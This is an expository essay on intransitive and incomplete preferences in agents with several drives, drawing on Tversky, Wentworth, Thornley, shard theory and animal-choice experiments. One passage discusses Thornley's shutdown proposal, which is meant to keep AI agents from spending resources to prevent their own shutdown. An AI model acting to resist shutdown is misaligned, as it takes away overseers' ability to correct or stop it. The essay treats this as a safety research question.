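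| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10,000 | $9,000 | $8,000 | $7,000 |
| B | $9,000 | $8,000 | $7,000 | $10,000 |
| C | $8,000 | $7,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 |
| D | $7,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 | $8,000 |

Each gamble offers the same four prizes with the same chances, so someone who went by average utility would be indifferent among them. But A pays $1,000 more than B in three states and $3,000 less in the fourth, and B compares the same way with C, C with D, and D with A. Someone who prefers whichever gamble pays more in most states therefore prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. Someone who especially fears regretting a missed $3,000 may have the opposite cycle, as would someone who cubed the differences before adding them up.

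The dimensions in Tversky's theorem can therefore be states rather than drives. If an agent uses the same curved function on every dimension, a cycle shows that it compares options on at least three dimensions, but these may all belong to one drive.

In a related result, *Transitive regret* (Bikhchandani and Segal, 2011) concludes that people who choose between gambles by anticipated regret must have intransitive preferences unless those preferences fit expected utility theory. *Counterexamples to "Transitive Regret"* (Chang and Liu, 2024) disproves another proposition from that paper, that a person with transitive and continuous regret-based preferences must be indifferent between gambles with the same distribution of prizes. The 2011 paper's main theorem also assumes that preferences are monotonic, which the disproved proposition doesn't.

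### Cycles that a test can miss

Tversky's theorem guarantees that a nonlinear agent with three drives has intransitive preferences over some options, but a tester might not test those options. For example, the robot that raises differences to the power of 1.5 ranks X, Y and Z in the same order as the adding robot, as does a robot that uses any other power between 0.5 and about 1.7.

We can reveal these robots' preference cycles by keeping X, with component utilities (3,1,0), and adding two options, V = (0,3,1) and W = (1,0,3). The adding robot is indifferent among the three because each has a total of 4. But the component differences for X minus V, V minus W and W minus X are always 3, −2 and −1 in some order, so the transformed differences add up to f(3) − f(2) − f(1) each time. Any power above 1 makes this sum positive and produces the cycle X over V over W over X, while any power between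 0 and 1 makes it negative and reverses the cycle.

Even this test can miss a nonlinear function. Suppose the robot uses f(d) = d + 0.1 sin(2πd), which adds a small wave to a straight line. This function meets all of Tversky's requirements, but it isn't linear, since f(0.25) is 0.35 and f(0.5) is only 0.5. The wave is zero at every whole number, so if all the component utilities are whole numbers, the robot chooses exactly as if it were adding, however many options we test. The theorem assumes that the drives can also take every value in between.

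A slightly curved function rarely produces a cycle on randomly chosen options. Three options can form a cycle only if their linear totals are so close that the curve's small effect outweighs the gaps between them. If we halve the curve's effect, the gaps must be about half as large for a cycle to form. Since two independent gaps must both be that small, the rate of cycles falls to roughly a quarter. So finding no cycles in a random test is almost no evidence against a slight curve.

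Klimenko (2015), in *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World*, distinguishes preferences that are transitive on the current set of options from a rule that is transitive in general. He illustrates this with a magazine that sells web, print and combined subscriptions. A buyer counts print as 1 point better than web, the combined subscription as 2 points better than either, and every $30 saved as 1 point.

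| Comparison | Web $60, print $120, both $120 | Web $60, print $80, both $130 |
|---|---|---|
| Web against both | 0 | 1/3 |
| Both against print | 2 | 1/3 |
| Print against web | −1 | 1/3 |

At the first set of prices, the buyer is indifferent between the web and combined subscriptions and prefers either to print, so there is no cycle. At the other prices, the same rule produces a cycle in which the buyer prefers web to the combined subscription, the combined subscription to print, and print to web.

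In each case, the three numbers add up to 1. Changing the prices can spread this sum more evenly among the three numbers but can't alter it, because the price differences cancel around the loop. Klimenko proves in general that if the strengths of preference around a loop don't add up to zero, combining them with a consistent criterion can produce a cycle. So if we can measure how strongly an agent prefers each option, we may detect a hidden intransitivity without seeing a cycle.

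The frequency of an agent's choices may provide such a measure. Tversky extends his model to agents that don't always choose the same way by assuming that the chance of choosing A over B rises with A's total against B. He shows that with at least three drives, such an agent satisfies weak stochastic transitivity everywhere only if it also satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose a robot raises differences to the power of 0.75 and chooses by the Bradley–Terry curve. It picks Z over Y 75% of the time and Y over X 75%, but Z over X only 70%. These choices contain no cycle, but they violate strong stochastic transitivity, so there must be cyclic majorities among some other options, such as V, W and X.

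The shortcut doesn't work with two drives. If the cubing robot cares only about clean floors and quiet, its totals are 19 for X against Y, 19 for Y against Z and 2 for X against Z. On the same curve, it almost always picks X over Y and Y over Z, but picks X over Z only 88% of the time. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, even though the robot's functions match and can never produce a cycle. With one drive, this violation can't happen, because the largest of the three differences has the largest effect. So for an agent known to follow this rule, choice frequencies can reveal a second dimension that a test for cycles would miss.

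Measuring frequencies requires repeated choices, and Tversky recommends repeating a few well-chosen comparisons many times instead of testing many options once or twice. With *k* options, where *k* is odd, at most a fraction (k + 1)/(4(k − 2)) of the triples can be cyclic. This maximum is half with five options, but barely more than a quarter with many. Since an agent that chose at random would also produce cycles in a quarter of triples, counting cycles can't distinguish random choice from the most cyclic preferences possible.

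### Weaker assumptions

The three parts of Tversky's theorem don't apply unchanged to functions with flat stretches. If two drives each have one vote, their functions match, but indifference can still be intransitive. For example, (2,1) beats (1,0) on both drives, yet both options tie with (0,3).

Klimenko cites a result by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng about agents that ignore small differences on every drive and add up the larger ones in full. With one drive, only indifference can be intransitive. With two drives, strict cycles are possible if the thresholds differ after weighting, and with three drives they are possible even if the thresholds are equal. For example, a robot that ignores differences of up to 1.5 prefers X to V, V to W and W to X, by 1 point each time.

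Other researchers have asked which patterns of preference fit a drive-by-drive rule. Most early answers assumed a rich set of options, as Tversky's proof does. *On Nonstandard Nontransitive Additive Utility* (1992) instead gives a necessary and sufficient condition for preferences to fit a general additive rule on any subset of the possible options, without assuming that those preferences are transitive, complete or continuous.

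*'Additive difference' models without additivity and subtractivity* (Bouyssou and Pirlot, 2004) goes further and drops both the subtraction and the addition. In its models, one function compares the options on each drive and another combines the results. The models also avoid unnecessary assumptions about the set of options, which makes them easier to apply to a small test. However, the loosest ones rule out almost nothing. Even if each comparison must favour an option more as its own value rises and less as its rival's value rises, any pattern of preferences fits, provided no drive has more distinguishable levels than there are real numbers. A good fit is evidence of how the agent chooses only if the combining function meets further conditions.

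## Drives that can each veto a change

An agent with several drives can avoid preference cycles without adding up their scores. Suppose each drive can veto any swap that would lower its own score, and the agent accepts every other swap. John Wentworth illustrates this rule in *Why Subagents?* (2019) with a two-member committee choosing a pizza. One member cares only about getting pepperoni, and the other only about getting mushrooms.

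| Pizza | Pepperoni member | Mushroom member |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both toppings | 1 | 1 |

The committee will swap plain cheese for any other pizza, and a pizza with either topping for one with both. It won't swap pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni, because either swap would leave one member worse off, so it keeps whichever it has. An indifferent agent would be willing to swap back and forth.

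### Transitive but incomplete

When each drive can veto a change, an agent prefers A to B if no drive scores A lower and at least one scores it higher. If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, no drive scores A lower than B or B lower than C. So no drive scores A lower than C, and at least one scores it higher, which means the agent prefers A to C. A preference cycle is impossible for any number of drives, because each step would raise at least one score and lower none, but every score would have to end where it started.

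These preferences are transitive, but they can be very incomplete. If the household robot gives each of its three drives a veto, it has no preference at all among X = (3,1,0), Y = (0,3,2) and Z = (2,0,4):

| Swap | Drives that veto it |
|---|---|
| X to Y | Clean floors |
| Y to Z | Quiet |
| Z to X | Battery |
| Y to X | Quiet, battery |
| Z to Y | Clean floors, battery |
| X to Z | Clean floors, quiet |

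The three swaps with a single veto are the ones that formed a cycle under majority rule.

A weighted sum with positive weights agrees with every unanimous preference and also settles the pairs that unanimity leaves open. Unanimity leaves all three of the robot's pairs open, so it doesn't stop the weights from producing any of the six orders. Wentworth calls numbers that are consistent with an agent's existing preferences a "weak" utility function. Pepperoni could get 1 and mushroom 2, or the reverse, and both would fit the committee's preferences equally well. But either choice treats the committee as having a hidden preference, when it has none and just keeps whichever topping it already has.

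### Counting the members

Wentworth points out that a committee of this kind can represent any cycle-free preferences over a finite set of options. The smallest number of members needed is called the *order dimension* of the preferences. The pizza committee needs two members, because a single member would either prefer one of the two single toppings or be willing to trade either for the other.

The order dimension of a vetoing agent's preferences can tell us more about its drives than an adding agent's choices can. Suppose the committee gains a third member, who wants olives, and chooses among pizzas with one or two toppings. It won't swap pepperoni for mushroom-and-olive, so some member must rank pepperoni higher. Likewise, some member must rank mushroom above pepperoni-and-olive, and some member must rank olive above pepperoni-and-mushroom. No member can hold two of these rankings. Because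 no member objects to an extra topping, someone who ranked pepperoni above mushroom-and-olive would also rank pepperoni above mushroom. If the same member ranked mushroom above pepperoni-and-olive, they would also have to rank mushroom above pepperoni, which is a contradiction. The committee's refusals alone therefore show that it has at least three members.

This works only if we already know that the agent decides by vetoes. Handfield's "fleepish" relation depends only on height. It ranks the 72-inch object above the 70-inch one but doesn't rank the 71-inch one against either. A committee needs two members to reproduce this pattern, even though there is only one drive.

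Order dimension can also be lower than the number of drives. The robot's refusals among X, Y and Z have order dimension 2, because two drives with opposite rankings would veto the same six swaps.

### Small improvements

An observer who offers the robot swaps will find that it keeps whichever of X and Y it already has. The robot could be indifferent between them and slightly reluctant to switch. The observer can test this by improving one option a little. Let X⁺ be (3.1,1,0), the same as X but with slightly cleaner floors. The robot accepts X⁺ in exchange for X. If it had been indifferent between X and Y, it would now prefer X⁺ to Y, but the quiet and battery drives still veto trading Y for X⁺, and the clean-floors drive still vetoes the reverse.

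*The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) uses the term *preferential gap* for a lack of preference that persists after some small improvement to one option. Thornley's example is a choice between careers as an accountant and as a clown, where a slightly higher salary for one may not settle the matter but a large enough raise would. The robot's gaps are harder to close, because it won't give up X for an improved Y until Y's clean-floors number reaches 3, however quiet Y is and however much battery it saves.

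Agents with one drive can behave in similar ways. A robot that needs a large gain before it will switch also keeps what it has, but it would refuse to swap X for X⁺, so the observer can rule it out. A robot that wants only its owner's approval, and swaps only when it is sure the owner would approve more, is harder to rule out. It may be sure that the owner prefers X⁺ to X without knowing how either compares with Y. Thornley accepts that some gaps come from uncertainty but doubts that all do, since someone can know everything about two ice cream flavours and still have no preference between them.

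### Forced choices

Most tests of transitivity don't let the agent keep what it has. They offer two options and require a choice. When the robot holds neither X nor Y, the veto rule doesn't choose between them, so something else has to, such as a coin flip or a habit of taking the first option listed. The robot will seem indifferent if it flips a coin and seem to have a strict preference if it follows the habit, so a tester who looks only at that pair won't discover that the veto rule left the choice undecided.

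Forcing the robot to choose can also make its preferences look cyclic when they are not. Suppose the robot takes the option listed first whenever its drives disagree, and the list is X, Y, X⁺. It picks X over Y and Y over X⁺ because of their order on the list, but it picks X⁺ over X because it prefers X⁺.

If the robot flips a coin instead, it picks both X over Y and Y over X⁺ a quarter of the time, and these choices form a loop with its preference for X⁺ over X. Asking each question an odd number of times and taking the majority answer doesn't help, because each majority is still a coin flip. The frequencies are more informative because they violate strong stochastic transitivity. The robot picks Y over X⁺ half the time and X⁺ over X every time, so the condition requires it to pick Y over X every time, but it does so only half the time.

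Thornley defines a lack of preference between two options as sometimes choosing one and sometimes the other, whereas Wentworth defines it as keeping what one has. The definitions suit different tests, and the difference matters in the debate about whether such preferences can last.

### Contracts that complete preferences

Wentworth was originally interested in financial markets, where each trader can refuse a trade that would leave them worse off. He argued in 2019 that nobody could exploit such a market even though no single utility function described it. Nate Soares later changed Wentworth's mind. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that the members of such a group have reason to agree to give up some of their vetoes.

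In its example, John and David share a pizza and receive three random offers to replace it. Either of them can veto any offer. Suppose they start with cheese and each offer is equally likely to be any of the five pizzas.

| Pizza | John's utility | David's utility | Chance of ending with it, all vetoes kept | Chance with a contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 48.8% | 48.8% |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 | 23.2% | 28.0% |
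| Anchovy | 1 | 3 | 16.8% | 16.8% |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 | 10.4% | 5.6% |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. Under the contract, John gives up this veto, and David draws lots at signing and gives up his with probability 7/9. This probability leaves the chance of ending with anchovy unchanged. The only effect is that they sometimes end with pepperoni instead of mushroom, so both gain on average.

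Wentworth and Lorell argue that a contract like this is possible whenever an agent prefers one option to another and leaves some other option unranked against both. They call such preferences *strongly incomplete*. When no options fit this pattern, the agent's unranked options can share a score, and it behaves much like an agent with a single utility function. X, Y and Z don't fit the pattern, but adding the small improvement X⁺ creates a case that does, because the agent prefers X⁺ to X and ranks neither against Y.

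Once the lots are drawn, a single score describes all of John and David's swaps. If David lost his veto, they rank the pizzas sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. If he kept it, the order is the same except that pepperoni and anchovy tie. John and David still have different tastes, so complete preferences are no better evidence of a single drive than the absence of cycles is.

Wentworth and Lorell list some unresolved issues in their argument. John and David consider future offers when they sign the contract but ignore them when they trade. That would be odd in two people, but less odd if a designer or evolution had fixed the preferences in advance. John and David also need to expect the same offers, or there may be no probabilities that both find acceptable.

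### A different decision rule

Thornley had a practical reason to object. *The Shutdown Problem* proposes training AI agents to have no preference between being shut down earlier and later, so that they won't use resources to prevent or cause their own shutdown. That safeguard could disappear if agents tend to complete their preferences.

Thornley replies that the argument relies on one decision rule, under which the agent compares each offer only with what it has now and refuses unless every drive agrees. Suppose the robot has X and is offered Y, and will be offered X⁺ next only if it accepts Y. Under the veto rule, it refuses Y and ends up with X, when it could have had X⁺. But the robot could compare whole plans and reject any that leaves it with something worse than another plan would. It would then accept Y and either keep it or, if the rule allows exchanges between unranked options,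 swap it for X⁺.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) proves that agents following a rule of this kind never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, even when they are uncertain about what will happen, and that they don't have to complete their preferences first. This undercuts the claim that avoiding such losses requires a utility function, though it doesn't show that John and David would be wrong to sign.

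Gustafsson has a different objection. Suppose the robot can take X⁺ now or move on to a choice between X and Y. It might move on and then take X, which is worse than X⁺. Thornley's remedy is a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option already rejected. Gustafsson objects that once X⁺ is gone, the agent has no reason to rule out X, because Y is no better than X. This is a serious objection if the question is what a rational agent should do, but it has less force as a prediction of what a robot will do, since someone could build one that followed the policy anyway.

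A robot with this policy reliably picks Y over X after turning down X⁺, so an observer who missed the earlier choice would think it preferred Y. Petersen considers whether a long series of choices could make such an agent behave as if its preferences were complete, and proves that some sets of options always remain unranked, however many choices the agent faces. Thornley still regards it as an open problem how to ensure that a trained agent avoids losses by following such a policy rather than by completing its preferences.

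### Silent drives

The proof that unanimity can't cycle assumes that every drive gives every option a number. Muñoz's example of Alan, Betty and Chico, who each exist in only two of three outcomes, breaks that assumption:

- A = (10, none, 5)
- B = (5, 20, none)
- C = (none, 5, 20)

Muñoz uses these triples to model the view that morality is about making people happy, not about creating happy people, so no life is better or worse for a person than not existing. The model uses the unanimity rule, except that it leaves a drive out of a comparison if the drive has no number for one of the options.

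A robot with these three drives would go round the same cycle as before, swapping A for C, C for B, and B for A. Alan's number goes from 10 to none, from none to 5, and from 5 back to 10. His drive can't veto the drop from 10 to 5 because it happens over two swaps, each with a number missing. The other two drives each have a drop from 20 to 5 hidden in the same way, so whenever a drive has both numbers to compare, the change is an improvement.

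Counting missing scores as zero and adding the scores for each option removes the cycle. The totals are 15 for A, 25 for B and 25 for C, so B and C tie and both beat A. Averaging only the available scores gives 7.5, 12.5 and 12.5, which is the same order. Either method gives each option a single score that stays the same in every comparison.

The robot could also keep the vetoes and count a missing number as zero. Every swap among the three would then lower somebody's number to zero, so the robot would refuse them all. It would also refuse them all if a drive with a missing number blocked a swap instead of dropping out. But counting a missing number as zero is a substantive decision. It treats Betty's absence from A as a loss to her, which contradicts the view about making people happy. Zero may be equally arbitrary for a drive in a machine, such as a shard that is inactive in some contexts.

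With silent drives, a loop of three options requires at least three drives. Each step needs a drive that favours it, so with only two drives, one would favour two steps. That drive would have a number for all three options and would veto the remaining step. Two drives are enough for a loop of four. A robot that starts with (1,3) will swap it for (2, none), then (3,1), then (none, 2), then (1,3) again. One drive can't produce a loop of any length, because it would need a number for every option and would then veto at least one step. So if we know that an agent decides by vetoes and drops silent drives, a cycle in its preferences shows that it has more than one drive.

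## Weights that change with the situation

A drive can have a number for every option and still have no effect on a choice because the situation doesn't activate it. Shards, by definition, are active only in certain contexts. In a weighted sum, such a drive has zero weight in some situations and positive weight in others. The proof that preferences can't cycle assumes constant weights, so it doesn't apply to an agent with these drives. Whether that agent's preferences can cycle depends on what makes the weights change.

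### Weights set by the pair

Suppose only one of the household robot's drives acts in each comparison.

| Comparison | Active drive | Scores | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | Clean floors | 3 to 0 | X |
| Y against Z | Quiet | 3 to 0 | Y |
| Z against X | Battery | 4 to 0 | Z |

Each choice follows a weighted sum, with a weight of 1 on one drive and 0 on the others. Because the drive with the weight of 1 changes with the situation, the robot prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

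Weights that depend on the pair can also produce any other pattern of preferences, provided each option in a pair beats the other on at least one drive. If A is ahead on one drive and B on another, enough weight on the first drive makes A win, and enough on the second makes B win, even if the other drives keep some weight. Each pair's weights can be set independently, so any combination of results is possible. Three options allow eight patterns of strict preference, of which six are orders and two are cycles. Five options allow 1,024 patterns, of which only 120 are orders.

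If an agent's weights can change with the situation, we learn almost nothing about its choices from knowing that it uses a weighted sum. If no weight is negative, the agent still never prefers one option to another unless it is better on at least one drive. This prevents cycles in an agent with one drive, but not in an agent with two.

The additive-difference rules all use weights that change with the situation. A rule that transforms a difference *d* into f(d) makes the same choices as a sum that gives the drive a weight of f(d)/d. For the robot that cubes differences, the weight is *d*², so the three drives have weights of 9, 4 and 4 when it compares X with Y. Under majority rule, the weight is 1 divided by the size of the difference, so the weights are 1/3, 1/2 and 1/2. A threshold sets the weight to zero when the difference is small.

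Rescaling the drives for each pair also divides each difference by its own size, leaving only its sign, so the robot's equally weighted sum became a majority vote.

Minds may do something similar. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* argues that a mind with no common scale for its values gains nothing from recording more than how the options rank on each value. Such a mind must sometimes be open to inconsistent choices, by an argument that parallels Arrow's. Psychologists also describe a *range effect*, in which the same difference counts for more when the options cover a narrower range. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004) gives the example of two foods that arrive after 4 and 10 seconds. The 6-second gap is the whole range, as any gap is when there are only two options. If a third food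 arrives after 20 seconds, the same gap is only 37.5% of the range.

A milder version is *selective integration*, a model in which people give less weight to the lower-ranked values on each attribute. *Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice* considers it as an explanation of how an unavailable option affects people's choice between two others.

Selective integration can also produce cycles. Under equal weights, X = (3,1,0) tied with V = (0,3,1) and W = (1,0,3). If the robot halves the lower value on each drive before adding, V beats X, W beats V, and X beats W, each by 4 to 3.5. Any amount of suppression produces this cycle here, because it lowers only the losing option's total in each comparison.

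### Weights set by the options on offer

A shard is most naturally triggered when the agent sees what the shard favors. Suppose that seeing X activates the robot's clean-floors drive, seeing Y activates its quiet drive, and seeing Z activates its battery drive. An active drive scores both options with a weight of 1.

| Comparison | Active drives | Scores | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | Clean floors, quiet | 4 to 3 | X |
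| Y against Z | Quiet, battery | 5 to 4 | Y |
| Z against X | Battery, clean floors | 6 to 3 | Z |

This is another cycle, and it doesn't require a contrived assignment of drives to pairs, because each option adds its own drive to the comparison.

The cycle disappears if an active drive adds only to the score of the option that triggered it. X then scores 3, Y scores 3 and Z scores 4, whatever each is compared with, so Z comes first and the other two tie. More generally, an agent can use different weights for different options without creating a cycle, as long as each option always has the same weights. The robot's preferences cycled when it used the weights (4,1,1), (1,2,1) and (1,1,1) for three different pairs. If it used them for X, Y and Z respectively, the options would score 13, 8 and 6, and there would be no cycle.

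Options can still have fixed scores if seeing one changes only how much the agent values that option, and not how much it values the alternative. If seeing juice only makes a baby want juice more, juice can have a fixed score. But if seeing juice makes the baby thirsty, so that milk becomes more attractive too, the value of milk depends on whether juice is next to it.

### Weights set by a state

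The weights may instead depend on something unrelated to the options, such as the time of day or how hungry the agent is. Suppose the robot gives one drive a weight of 4 and the other two a weight of 1. The drive with the weight of 4 is clean floors when guests are due, quiet at night, and battery when its charge is low.

| State | X against Y | Y against Z | Z against X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guests due | X (13 to 5) | Z (12 to 5) | X (13 to 12) |
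| Night | Y (14 to 7) | Y (14 to 6) | X (7 to 6) |
| Low charge | Y (11 to 4) | Z (18 to 11) | Z (18 to 4) |

Each row is a transitive order, so a tester who asks all three questions in one state will never find a cycle. But if the tester asks about X and Y before the guests arrive, about Y and Z that night, and about Z and X when the battery is low, the recorded answers are X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. The robot's preferences are not cyclic at any of those moments.

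We can tell the two cases apart by asking every question in every state. If the weights depend on the pair being compared, each column of the table has the same answer in all three rows, and every row is a cycle. If the weights depend on the state, the answers within a column vary, and every row is a consistent ranking.

Apparent cycles of this kind are often harmless. Schuck-Paim and colleagues describe a diner who prefers lamb to ice cream before a meal, ice cream to coffee just after eating, and coffee to lamb a little later. These choices are not irrational, because the diner's appetite changes between them.

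A change of state can even reverse a drive. In a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, Quintin Pope described an experiment in which researchers sprayed very salty water into rats' mouths. The rats disliked it and avoided the sprayer. The researchers then injected them with a compound that mimics severe salt deprivation, and the rats went straight to the sprayer, although they had had only unpleasant experiences there.

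In terms of a weighted sum, the rats' weight on salt changed from negative to positive. This kind of change can create an apparent cycle even with only one drive. Suppose a rat cares only about saltiness and can have plain water, weak brine or strong brine. Before the injection, it prefers plain water to weak brine and weak brine to strong brine. Afterwards, it prefers strong brine to plain water. Combining the preferences from before and after the injection would give a cycle.

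### Hungry starlings

An animal has to learn what its options are by trying them, and trying them may change its state. Schuck-Paim and colleagues suspected that this explained some earlier reports of irrational choices by animals. They tested the idea on starlings, which pecked at coloured keys for food.

| Option | Food units | Delay | Units per second of delay | Units per second, counting the 60-second wait between trials |
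|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, later | 5 | 10 s | 0.50 | 0.071 |
| Smaller, sooner | 2 | 4 s | 0.50 | 0.031 |
| Slow decoy | 5 | 20 s | 0.25 | 0.063 |
| Small decoy | 1 | 4 s | 0.25 | 0.016 |

The experiment tested whether adding a poor option (a *decoy*) changes an animal's preference between two better ones, an inconsistency related to preference cycles but distinct from them. Researchers had taken such changes as evidence that animals value each option by comparing it with the others. But a starling that trains with the slow decoy also eats more than one that trains with the small decoy, so the decoys might change preferences by changing how hungry the bird is.

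Ten starlings first chose between the two better options with no decoy present. They also received free food to match what each decoy would have added to their diet. The birds favoured the larger, later option more strongly when they got less free food (p < 0.008), so hunger alone could shift their preferences.

Twelve other starlings then trained with each decoy in turn, for 20 sessions per decoy. Six of them ate only what they earned. When these birds chose between the two better options, they again tended to favour the larger, later one more strongly in the treatment with less food, though the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.06). That preference also grew faster during a session in this treatment (p = 0.006), as expected if the difference in food built up with each trial. The other six received extra food that made their intake equal in both treatments, and the decoy had no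 detectable effect on their preference (p = 0.68).

Another comparison supports the same conclusion. Within a single treatment, the decoy's presence at the moment of choice had no significant effect on either group of birds. Inconsistencies appeared only in the birds with uncontrolled intake, and only when Schuck-Paim and colleagues compared trials across the two treatments.

The experiment had six birds in each group, so it could easily have missed a small direct effect of the decoys. Hunger also changed the strength of the starlings' preference more than its direction. In the experiment without decoys, the starlings favoured the larger, later option overall. A change of state can create an apparent cycle only if it reverses at least one preference, as salt deprivation did in rats.

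Schuck-Paim and colleagues also reinterpret two earlier experiments. In one, grey jays chose between one raisin 0.3 metres inside a tube and three raisins 0.7 metres inside another. Going further in probably felt more dangerous. Jays that had previously chosen between one raisin and three were less willing to go for the three raisins than jays that had only been offered single raisins. But the first group had collected about 62 raisins each and the second only about 25, so the second group may just have had more to gain.

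In the other study, hummingbirds chose between two artificial flowers that yielded 81.9 and 92.0 joules per second. Their preference for the richer flower strengthened when a third flower, yielding 59.5, became available. The birds visited the third flower about 20% of the time, which would have lowered their energy intake by roughly 6% if they had split their remaining visits evenly between the original two. It is unclear whether so small a drop could explain the stronger preference, and Schuck-Paim and colleagues call for further analysis. They don't claim that changes of state explain every inconsistency in animal choice.

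In these experiments the menu affected the animal's state, and the state affected the weights. An observer who saw only the menus and the choices would conclude that the weights depended on the options. Researchers could separate the two explanations in the starling experiment because they controlled the birds' food. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* also warns that intransitive triples may appear when a test mixes different motivations. It recommends that researchers report how many occur whenever they build a ranking from pairs.

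### The strongest bid wins

Shard theorists say that shards bid for plans but, as Chan noted, they don't specify how the bids combine. The simplest suggestion is that the strongest bid wins, but this can mean two things.

If each drive bids its component utility for each option, the option with the highest single bid wins. This is the same as ranking options by their highest component utility, which can't produce a cycle.

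Alternatively, each drive's influence may depend on how much the options differ in satisfying it, so that the drive with the largest difference determines the choice.

| Comparison | Clean floors | Quiet | Battery | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 3 for X | 2 for Y | 2 for Y | X |
| Y against Z | 2 for Z | 3 for Y | 2 for Z | Y |
| Z against X | 1 for X | 1 for X | 4 for Z | Z |

Under this rule, the robot prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. The rule is the limit of the one that raises each difference to a power, as the power becomes very large. It gives all the weight to one drive, which depends on the pair being compared. It selects the same drives as the one-drive-per-pair assignment at the start of this section, so that assignment follows from a rule.

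As with cubing, an agent with only two drives makes the same choices under this rule as it would by adding them, so its preferences can't cycle.

Which version suits shards may depend on how sophisticated they are. A simple shard that reacts to a red disk by reaching for it doesn't consider what else is available, so its bid depends only on the lollipop. A shard that can plan has a reason to compare options, because it gains little by bidding high if it would do almost as well under the alternative. Similarly, a buyer at an auction won't pay much for a painting when a similar one is coming up next. More capable shards could therefore be more prone to cycles, unless they also learn to bargain.

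### Bids, contexts and growing coherence

In Pope and Turner's account of bidding, an active shard makes some plans more likely and others less. This fits both a sum over the active shards and the version in which the highest single bid wins. Nothing in it suggests that a shard compares its stake in one plan with its stake in another. On this account, any cycles would have to come from shards switching on and off.

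On the podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan brought up people who keep Oreos away from themselves because they know they would want to eat them. Pope replied that someone who weighed a fixed value for Oreos against a fixed value for fitness would have no reason to do this. But if the sight of an Oreo activates a shard that is otherwise inactive, the shards that are already active can prevent this by leading the person to keep Oreos out of sight.

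Suppose eating an Oreo scores 2 on sweetness and −1 on fitness, and not eating it scores 0 on both. With no Oreo in view, the person gives sweetness a weight of 1 and fitness a weight of 3, so eating one scores −1. With an Oreo in view, the weights swap and eating it scores 5. The person therefore plans not to eat Oreos but eats one when it is in view. Each set of weights gives a transitive order, so hiding the Oreos is evidence that the weights change, not that any preferences are cyclic. Hiding them also makes the change harder to observe, because the person avoids the situations that would reveal it.

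*Shard Theory* gives a similar example of someone who alternates between binge drinking and avoiding bars. A coalition of shards keeps the drinking shard inactive by avoiding anything related to alcohol, but the drinking shard takes over once the person encounters a cue. This too is a change of state. By contrast, Udell's description of shards as terms in a utility function implies fixed weights, at least if the terms apply in every context.

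Udell also suggests how shards might move from one arrangement to the other. Shards that negotiate well could look for a common policy to follow whenever they are active. The policy would have to satisfy each shard in the contexts where that shard operates, but its recommendations elsewhere would be left open. An agent like this could be consistent in familiar situations and unpredictable in new ones, so a tester who found no cycles among familiar options would have little reason to expect none among unfamiliar ones.

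Pope used to think that shards would eventually make every trade that benefited them all. He told AXRP that he now considers this possible in principle, but that it would take an enormous amount of computation. To settle on the right weights, an agent would have to predict the contexts it will face and how strongly each shard will be active in them, and the number of possible inputs is probably exponentially large. Errors in these predictions would give it the wrong weights. Pope therefore expects values to look more like "negotiated coalitions" than a single final objective.

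Filan objected that the brain also learns to assess its own thoughts, and that these assessments might steer a person towards behaving like an expected utility maximizer after all. Pope replied that any utility function describing such a person would be extremely complicated.

Pope describes the difficulty of getting the weights right across all contexts. Avoiding cycles is much easier, since any fixed weights will do, including bad ones. So his argument gives a reason to doubt that a shard agent will ever trade off its values ideally, but only a weak reason to expect cycles.

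As shard theorists describe them, shards don't meet the fixed-weight condition across contexts, and they may or may not meet it within one. Pope thinks that scanning a list of foods activates a different set of shards than philosophical reflection does. If a tester asks only about foods, always in the same way, much the same shards may be active throughout. The tester would then find few cycles, however many shards the agent had. For cycles to appear, the foods themselves would have to activate shards that also affect how the agent judges the alternatives.

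### How trained networks combine goals

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, give a reason to expect drives to combine by addition. They treat a network as a group of subagents, each of which assigns a probability to every outcome. A subagent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of that probability. The network adds these utilities with fixed weights and converts the totals back into probabilities.

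Suppose two equally weighted subagents assign probabilities to outcomes A and B. One gives A 80% and B 20%, and the other gives A 30% and B 70%. Their odds for A are 4 and 3/7. The combined odds are the square root of their product, about 1.3, so the network gives A about 57%.

The last layer of most neural networks computes a score for each output, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Lee and colleagues point out that if the scores are a sum of separate contributions, the contributions combine in exactly this way. For a fixed set of subagents and weights, the log odds around any loop of outcomes add up to zero, so there is no cycle. Averaging the subagents' probabilities is different because it amounts to picking one subagent at random to decide.

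However, their analysis covers a single step with a fixed context. A language model's context includes the question it is asked, so the subagents may contribute differently when it chooses between X and Y than when it chooses between Y and Z. Adding up scores in the last layer therefore doesn't prevent cycles across separate questions. Only experiments can show whether the subagents' weights in a network stay the same when the pair changes.

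Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, provide some of the best evidence so far. They trained small neural networks to find an object in a maze, such as a blue diamond, and in most cases trained them again on a second object, such as a red cross. Each training maze in the main analysis contained only one object. They then placed each network in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tested all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects, with 100 mazes per pair. The set included a colour and two shapes that had never been goals in training.

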